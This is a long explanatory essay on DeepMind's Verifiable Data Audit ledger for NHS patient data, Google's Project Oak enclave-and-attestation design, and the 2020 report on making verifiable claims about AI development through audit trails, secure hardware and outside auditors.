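DeepMind had already announced a technical remedy in November 2016, when it signed a new contract with the trust and promised a system that would let the hospital check who had used patient data, when and why. The campaign group medConfidential, which had complained to the regulators about the original deal, noted a press report that Laurie was building the system. Suleyman and Laurie (2017) published the plan on 9 March in *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit*. They gave the example of a blood test, which the system would handle roughly as follows.

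1. The hospital sends a patient's creatinine result to DeepMind's servers, where a program runs the NHS algorithm on it to look for kidney injury.
2. The program adds an entry to a ledger. The entry identifies the data and gives the time and the reason for using them, in this case a check for possible acute kidney injury.
3. The ledger hashes the entry into a Merkle tree, as a certificate log does, and produces a new root.
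4. Authorised hospital staff see the entry on a web page, almost at once. They can search for particular kinds of use, or set an alarm for anything unusual.
5. The hospital, or another body that it trusts, checks the new root against the earlier ones. If DeepMind has deleted an old entry, or changed its stated reason from "research" to "care", the check fails.

DeepMind planned to build the ledger with Trillian, Google's open-source software for logs of this type. Suleyman and Laurie explained that the ledger did not need a blockchain, though journalists tended to call it one. The health service already had hospitals and national bodies that could verify a ledger without Bitcoin's energy-intensive computing. They wrote that, by some estimates, blockchains used as much power as Cyprus.

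Unlike certificates, medical records are private. Anyone may read a certificate log, but a log entry saying that a laboratory tested a named person for a disease is confidential medical information. The Verge's *Google’s AI subsidiary turns to blockchain technology to track UK health data* wrongly described the record as publicly accessible. At first only hospital staff would have had access. Suleyman told Quartz that patients might see their own entries one day, but that it was "a bit early" and DeepMind's duty was to the hospitals.

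### Four conditions

A ledger like this protects patients only if four conditions hold:

1. Every use of the data produces an entry.
2. Nobody can alter or remove an entry unnoticed.
3. Someone competent reads the entries.
4. Misuse has consequences.

The ledger's hashes make tampering detectable. DeepMind could still have tried to keep two versions of the ledger, as a dishonest certificate log might, but a hospital and a regulator can compare root hashes much more easily than millions of browsers can. However, the hashes protect only what the program wrote. If it wrote "kidney check" while doing something else, they would preserve the false entry. Quartz asked what would happen to honest mistakes in a record that nobody can change, and Suleyman answered that hospitals already had ways of dealing with errors.

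Ensuring that the ledger records every use of the data is much harder. Chrome rejects certificates that are missing from the logs, so a forger gains little by keeping one out, but a copy of a medical record can be read whether or not it was logged. A ledger with no suspicious entries therefore doesn't prove that the data was used properly unless someone has also shown that no program or person can reach the data without leaving an entry.

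Suleyman and Laurie listed the completeness of the ledger, which they called "No blind spots", as the first of their three technical challenges, and conceded that without it the concept "falls apart". They proposed formal methods, which are mathematical proofs of what a program can and cannot do, together with expert audits of the code and the data centre. They also wanted assurance about the hardware, which they described as an active research topic. These methods are sound, but each covers only part of the problem. A proof about one program does not exclude a second program on the same machine, and an audit of a data centre can be out of date after the next repair. In its July 2017 reply to DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), the company promised only "first steps" towards reducing the need for manual code audits. The claim that the ledger was complete would therefore still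 have depended for some time on people reading code, which Laurie knew from OpenSSL to be unreliable.

A ledger on DeepMind's servers would not show what happens to data after someone copies them into a spreadsheet. In a comment on Digital Health News' *Google’s DeepMind building health data audit tool to counter transparency fears* (2017), a clinical information analyst wrote that doctors who manage large groups of patients often copy the records into Excel. A hospital could forbid such copies, but the analyst doubted that clinicians would ever be satisfied with the official tools.

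The other two challenges were who could use the ledger and how much it could cover. A long list of entries would not help many patients, and a patients' group might have no right to see identifiable data. Suleyman and Laurie suggested trusted intermediaries, or verified summaries showing, for instance, whether anyone had run machine learning on a particular set of records. Trillian offered ways to verify a summary without opening the whole ledger. Coverage was difficult because the NHS has no single database, so a record can become hard to trace as it passes between a hospital, a family doctor and a patient's own device. Suleyman and Laurie proposed adding audit information to FHIR, an emerging standard for exchanging health records, while each organisation kept its own log.

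As for who would read the entries, Cloudflare's failure to notice the unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1 is not encouraging. A hospital would have many more entries to deal with and fewer specialists. Automatic alarms would help, but mainly against kinds of misuse that somebody had thought of in advance. George Danezis, a professor of security engineering at University College London, was more hopeful. He told Digital Health News that the cryptography would make it likelier that auditors found violations, and that culprits could not hide their trails. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, called the plan "very interesting". (Business Insider had listed Laurie as a director of that group the year before, so Killock was perhaps not the most detached of judges.)

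### An honest record of an unlawful use

The Royal Free case is the best test of whether misuse would have had consequences. If a perfect ledger had existed in October 2015, it would have accurately recorded that DeepMind was using the records to test Streams on the trust's instructions. The trust's staff would have found nothing wrong with the entries, because the trust had given those instructions. But the Commissioner objected that the trust had no lawful basis for giving them. Under the plan, the ledger's main reader would have been the hospital, which was the party that broke the law in this case.

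The ledger would therefore not have prevented the scandal, but it could have shortened it if a regulator or patients had also been able to read the ledger. The review panel praised the project in July 2017 and expected the ledger to remove many fears about misuse, but called it no substitute for open discussion of "how and why data should be used". Suleyman and Laurie had already written that the toughest challenges were not technical.

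medConfidential, one of DeepMind's sharpest critics, still wanted the ledger. In an October 2017 letter to civil society members of the Partnership on AI, an industry body that DeepMind had helped to found, the group called the work on Verifiable Data Audit "vital for AI safety at scale" (medConfidential, 2017). The same letter accused DeepMind of misleading the public and demanded consequences for companies that do so. One of the group's main complaints was about whether DeepMind had ever fed the Royal Free data to an AI, which a good ledger could have settled. In mid-2016 the company said plainly that it had not. By late 2017, the group wrote, the company's answers had become narrower, such as that no research project was under way. A complete ledger going back to 2015 would have answered the question in minutes, but even a mathematically sound one begun in 2017 could not, because it would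 not cover earlier uses of the data.

The consequences that did follow were legal and fairly mild. Under its undertaking, the trust commissioned an audit from the law firm Linklaters, which concluded in 2018 that the trust's current use of Streams was lawful. *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* (King, 2018) listed three recommendations that concerned DeepMind, including one to keep reviewing what staff with remote access did. medConfidential objected that the lawyers had excluded everything before their own appointment, and so had never said whether the trust was justified in handing over 1.6 million people's records. The objection is fair, and neither an audit of current practice nor a ledger could establish whether the handover was justified.

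### What DeepMind built

DeepMind hoped to have the first pieces of the ledger working in 2017. In July it was still promising to deliver logs of every access to stored patient data, by people and by machines, and reports for the hospitals later that year. In June 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) published DeepMind's own assessment of its progress, in which the company said it was "developing the foundations" of the system. A few days later, King (2018) wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that DeepMind was continuing to build it. DeepMind does not seem to have announced a launch after that, and it is unclear how much of the ledger ever existed. The company kept ordinary access logs, as it had before, but these lacked the protection against tampering that was the point of the project.

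IF's *Human-centred transparency for healthcare data* describes the London studio's prototypes of audit logs for patients, clinicians and auditors, all made with invented data. Patients found a complete log overwhelming, so IF designed the logs to show them a little at first and let them ask for more. Only one prototype reached hospitals, a device that let clinicians log in with their NHS cards.

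The ledger itself was probably not the obstacle. *Improving the auditability of access to data requests* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) presents a similar system called VAMS, built once with Trillian and once with a blockchain restricted to known members. VAMS lets people check who has used their data, helps auditors find breaches of policy, and produces public statistics that anyone can verify without seeing private records. But a working ledger does not solve the problem of access that is never logged, and DeepMind published no solution to that.

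The 2018 panel asked what would happen to DeepMind's voluntary promises if Alphabet, which owned both DeepMind and Google, ordered it to break them, and it urged DeepMind to find ways to make them binding. Five months later, in November 2018, the news came that Streams and its team would move to Google. DeepMind had repeatedly said that it would never link patient data to Google's accounts, products or services. In IT Pro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*, medConfidential's coordinator Phil Booth said that the staff had promised not to give Google the data, so their owners had handed over the whole team, "data included".

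DeepMind presented the move as a way to reach more patients with Google's expertise, and said that it was joining Google Health together with its hospital partners. Royal Free London told patients in September 2019 that the move would help the app to grow. The change of owner does not show that anyone connected the records to Google accounts, but a tamper-proof record of what the new owner did with the data would have been useful to the hospitals. Google announced in August 2021 that it was closing its health division, according to medConfidential's timeline.

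Laurie was still at DeepMind in March 2017 but had returned to Google by April 2020, when he was listed under Google Research. The published accounts of the hospital project do not give the date of his return.

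## Verifiable claims about AI: Project Oak and the 2020 report

By June 2019 Laurie was back at Google, in its research division, working on a problem the hospital ledger had not solved. A ledger can record how an organisation uses data, but it cannot stop a program from using the data without making an entry. On 23 June he presented Project Oak, an open-source Google project, at a workshop on formal methods. In *Project Oak*, Laurie (2019) wrote that the usual answer to how people can control data after handing it over "is that you don't", but he thought new hardware and better methods of proof might change that. It is not clear whether he started or led the project.

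Oak relies on enclaves, parts of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the computer's operator cannot read what runs inside. Laurie planned to keep data in enclaves at all times, with a policy attached that set out what anyone could do with it. The data would move to another enclave only if there was some assurance that the software there would obey the policy. Anyone who copied the data without permission would get only encrypted text.

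### A letter to translate

Suppose a woman wants an online service to translate a private letter. Her phone attaches a policy that allows the service only to translate the letter and return the result to her.

Before sending the letter, the phone asks the server for remote attestation, a proof signed by the server's hardware that shows which software the server is running. The processor hashed the software and its settings when the enclave started, and it signs that hash with a key built into the chip. The phone checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. If the operator has swapped in different software, the hashes differ and the phone does not send the letter.

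The hash identifies the program but doesn't show what it does. To find that out, someone has to read the source code and confirm that the program with that hash was built from exactly that code. Oak's code is public, and in June 2023 Google described how the project connects it to the program. An automated builder compiles the code and issues a signed statement of the tools and commands it used. The Oak team signs its own endorsement of the program only if that statement passes a series of checks.

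Laurie returned to the subject as one of eight coauthors of *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (Kocaoğullar, Marjanov and colleagues, 2024), which covers what attestation leaves out. The paper explains that Oak runs a builder on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so Google does not control every machine that could tamper with the result.

A dishonest operator could still endorse a doctored program and give it only to this one woman. Her phone therefore also requires proof that the endorsement is in a public append-only log, so a doctored version would leave a public trace. The proof is a short list of hashes, as in Certificate Transparency. Browsers accept a certificate log's promise to add an entry later, but Kocaoğullar and colleagues advise against such promises for programs, because a new release can usually wait until it is in the log. They also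 warn that an attacker might delay the log's updates for chosen internet addresses, and so steer one group of users to a bad version.

Once these checks succeed, the phone encrypts the letter so that only the enclave can read it. Suppose the translation program needs help with legal terms from another program in a second enclave. Like the phone, the first enclave asks for attestation and passes the letter on only if the second is running genuine Oak software, which will enforce the same policy and make the same checks before sending the letter anywhere else. The translation can leave the enclaves only in encrypted form or as the policy allows, in this case to the woman's phone. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), the report Laurie co-wrote, describes this design in an appendix and adds that the processing would leave a record that others could verify.

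### What attestation cannot show

If the translation program had a flaw like Heartbleed or a deliberate back door, attestation would still correctly confirm that the program was running. In 2019 Laurie proposed proving mathematically that every layer of the system, from the hardware and the compilers to the policy itself, behaves as it should. Where proof was impossible, outside experts would have to examine the system by less formal means, but few such experts were available. In a conference session on Oak and similar projects, MyData (2023) called the outside inspection system these projects need "at best in its infancy".

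Kocaoğullar and colleagues proposed three increasing levels of scrutiny. At the lowest level, the company's own reviewers sign a statement about each program and publish it in a log, so the company cannot later disown a release. At the middle level, outside reviewers with special access read the code, compile it themselves and publish signed findings. At the highest level, the code is open to everybody. The researchers do not expect openness to expose every flaw, and they cite Heartbleed as a reason. They add signed reviews to ordinary open source, which show who has reviewed a program and what they concluded. This is a sensible response to the problem Laurie had described in 2005 with relying on many eyes to find bugs, since it at least reveals when nobody has looked.

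Hardware is harder to verify than software. Anyone can compile a program twice and compare the results, but no comparable method can check on a large scale that a chip matches its published design. Apple photographs the components of its private AI servers at high resolution during manufacture, and a buyer could take apart randomly chosen chips. Kocaoğullar and colleagues consider such methods much weaker than the checks available for software, and they concede that their whole scheme depends on the hardware being correct.

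Sardar (2025), in *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*, pointed out that customers must still trust the cloud company that owns the machines to keep the service running and to report truthfully which machine they are using and where it is. A hospital legally required to keep its records in one country could therefore receive a valid attestation from a computer in another.

Oak also cannot make up for a bad policy. Brundage and colleagues wrote that it provides no privacy by default, and that compliance with some reasonable rules, such as a ban on commercial use, cannot be formally proved. Oak cannot control what people do with data they are allowed to see, either. In its early documentation, Project Oak assumed that recipients would not defeat the protections on their own devices to extract the data.

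### Private AI processing in 2025 and 2026

*Attested Noise Protocol for Low-TCB Trusted Execution Environments*, by the Google engineers Petrov and Naliuka, describes Oak as still a research project in early 2025. Its design seems to have become less ambitious. In the early version, a layer of Oak software in each enclave enforced the policy on the data. In a later description, Project Oak runs a "trusted application" in the enclave and proves to the user which application is running. This design is easier to build, but the user depends on reviewers to read each application and decide whether it treats the data properly.

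Apple has put a similar idea into wide use with Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes every production version of the software to a log. The blog Unmitigated Risk (2026) praised this design in April 2026, but said that enclaves in general have a record of vulnerabilities "that grows every year" and an attestation infrastructure that does not work at scale. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, was more favourable. It noted the vulnerabilities and the lack of security certification, but found that enclaves make attacks by the operator or by other customers more difficult. The two assessments are compatible. Enclaves are worth having as an extra barrier, but a company that relies on them alone cannot honestly promise that nobody will ever read the data.

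The processor hashes the software when the enclave starts, assuming that people have already examined it and that it will not change. That assumption can fail with AI agents, which may write a program in the middle of a task and run it at once. *Sharing is caring* (2026) therefore argues that data should stay confidential even when some of the programs that handle them are untrusted. A related paper, *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), stresses that an enclave alone does not prevent the software inside from sending data over the network or saving them to a disk. Somebody has to verify what the software does as well as which software it is. Laurie's original plan for Oak included that kind of control, which is still largely a subject for research.

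### Claims that outsiders can check

A company that runs a translation service might promise to keep letters private, treat all its users fairly and benefit society. By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published principles of this kind. The principles were not binding, and outsiders usually could not check whether a company followed them. Brundage and colleagues compared this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the technology, laws and institutions that keep it safe, not because the manufacturer advertises its commitment to safety.

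The 2020 report recommends that developers make verifiable claims, which it defines as falsifiable statements that people can support or challenge with evidence and arguments. "We will act in society's interests" is too vague to qualify. A developer could instead claim, "Only this program can read your letter, and it keeps no copy." That is specific enough to be proved false, and attestation, the source code and an outside audit could all provide evidence about it.

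This is a looser standard than formal verification, which seeks to prove a technical statement with certainty under given assumptions. Such proofs were rarely available for machine learning in 2020, because the models were too large for the existing methods and it was often unclear what a proof should establish. It is hard to state mathematically, for example, that a car recognises pedestrians. Formal tools could still find faults in the ordinary code around a model. In YOLO, a widely used vision program, researchers had found places where a memory error could load wrong but plausible numbers into the model. The output might then have looked normal, as Debian's weak keys did.

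The report borrowed a method from the nuclear and aviation industries for claims that have no proof. Engineers set out a claim, the evidence for it and an argument connecting the two, and a regulator can then challenge any of the three. An attestation, for instance, is good evidence that a certain program is running, but the argument that your letter is therefore private also depends on somebody having read the program.

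The ten recommendations cover institutions, software and hardware.

| Area | Who should act | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | A coalition of interested parties | Set up a task force on how to conduct and pay for outside audits |
| Institutions | AI developers | Have "red teams" attack their systems to find weaknesses, and share the methods |
| Institutions | AI developers | Try paying outsiders who find bias or safety problems |
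| Institutions | AI developers | Share more information about incidents |
| Software | Standards bodies, with universities and industry | Develop audit-trail requirements for safety-critical AI |
| Software | AI developers and funders | Support research into how models reach their results |
| Software | AI developers | Share tools for machine learning that protects privacy, and measure them by common standards |
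| Hardware | Industry and universities | Build security features into AI chips, or agree on how to use secure hardware |
| Hardware | At least one AI laboratory | Measure in detail the computing power that one project uses |
| Hardware | Government funders | Pay for more computing power for academics, so that they can test companies' claims |

### Audit trails and secure hardware

An audit trail is a traceable record of the steps in building or running a system. Airliners carry flight recorders, and safety standards for industries such as nuclear power specify in detail which records an engineer must keep. AI had no such standard in 2020, although developers could already save every change to their code, the logs of each training run and all of a model's outputs. Brundage and colleagues wanted the trail to start earlier, with the decision about what problem the system should solve, and to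 continue through the investigation of any accident. They asked for the standards to be free, since many technical standards cost money to read.

The 2020 report mentioned Verifiable Data Audit, DeepMind's hospital ledger, as one way to make people confident in audit trails. It still listed the ledger among "proposed projects" three years after DeepMind announced it. An AI developer's audit trail would share the ledger's main weakness, since it would reveal nothing about a training run that the developer never logged. The report's recommendation on computing power could help. If a company owns far more computing power than its declared projects used, an auditor has a reason to ask what the rest was used for.

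The hardware difficulty in 2020 was that enclaves existed mainly on general-purpose processors, while the largest AI models ran on specialised chips. Using an enclave could slow training only slightly. In one experiment, an image-recognition model took 12.9 minutes for each pass through the data inside an enclave and 12.3 minutes outside it, though accuracy fell from 92.4 to 90.8 per cent. But that was a modest model on an ordinary processor, and a chip designer would have to pay for new security features with every new design.

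This recommendation has been partly met. Nvidia's H100, a chip made for AI, supports confidential computing, and an enclave on the main processor can typically check the H100 and extend the enclave's protection to it. Brundage and colleagues also hoped for hardware that could guarantee a model never leaves a particular chip. Such hardware would protect the developer against theft and could let an auditor examine a secret model without being able to take it away.

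### Laurie's part in the report

Laurie is 28th of the 59 authors. The first five led the work, and the others appear roughly in order of contribution. He is one of four consecutive authors from Google Research. The report grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. Laurie is not on the list of attendees, so he probably joined afterwards, when the organisers looked for authors with other kinds of expertise.

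Specialists drafted the sections on subjects they knew, and the lead authors and others then revised them heavily. The report has an appendix on Oak, a project Laurie had presented the year before, and refers to Verifiable Data Audit, which he had announced with Suleyman. This suggests that he helped with these passages, but the report does not identify who wrote them, and some authors contributed only research or comments. The other three authors from Google Research might equally have written the appendix.

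Authorship implied agreement with everything in the report only for the lead authors, so the report can't be taken as a statement of Laurie's views on AI. He has written publicly about how to control data and check software, including AI companies' software. He does not seem to have said how dangerous he thinks AI is, or whether he shares the fears about advanced systems that some of his coauthors have expressed.

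### What a verified claim leaves out

Brundage and colleagues did not think verifiable claims would be enough, so the report also called for regulation. The easiest claims to check are narrow, such as a model's score on a safety test, while the public mostly wants to know whether the system is safe. People may also never check claims they could check, as happened with Cloudflare's certificates. And proof that a company has broken its word may achieve little if the people it harmed have no power to make it change.

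Evidence may also matter less to people than engineers would like. ODI, a British institute that studies the use of data, used Oak to investigate what makes people trust such systems. It found that principles often mattered more to people than whether the technology worked, and that technical openness addressed only some people's concerns. This is a serious objection to any plan that expects proof to produce trust. The 2020 report's partial answer was that trust should be in proportion to the evidence. On that view, it is a mistake to distrust a sound system or to trust a company because of its principles.

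Better explanations may reduce both mistakes. In a study of more than 800 non-experts, Kocaoğullar and colleagues found that participants were more comfortable sharing data with more outside review. Adding a minute of explanation to an introductory video at least halved the rate of common misconceptions. But the study measured how people felt about a system described to them, and a company could presumably make people just as comfortable with a bad system by describing it well.

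### Outside auditors

Most people will never read a model's code or check an attestation, so they depend on auditors. The 2020 report proposed giving auditors private access to information and systems that developers have good reason to keep from the public, such as trade secrets, personal data and systems that criminals could misuse. There was no established way to audit an AI system or agreement on who should pay, so the report's first recommendation was only to set up a task force.

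An audit may also describe a different system from the one people use. Amazon published the findings of an audit of Nitro, the technology that protects its cloud customers' data while programs process it. Kocaoğullar and colleagues point out that the audit gives no technical guarantee that the designs the auditors examined match those in Amazon's data centres. For software, attestation could help by letting a customer check that the server is running the same program that an auditor examined and signed a finding about.

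People who cannot see the private evidence still have to rely on the auditor's competence and independence, and an auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues wanted governments and civil society to hold auditors to account. They also suggested licensing auditors, though they doubted that one licence could cover so varied a field.
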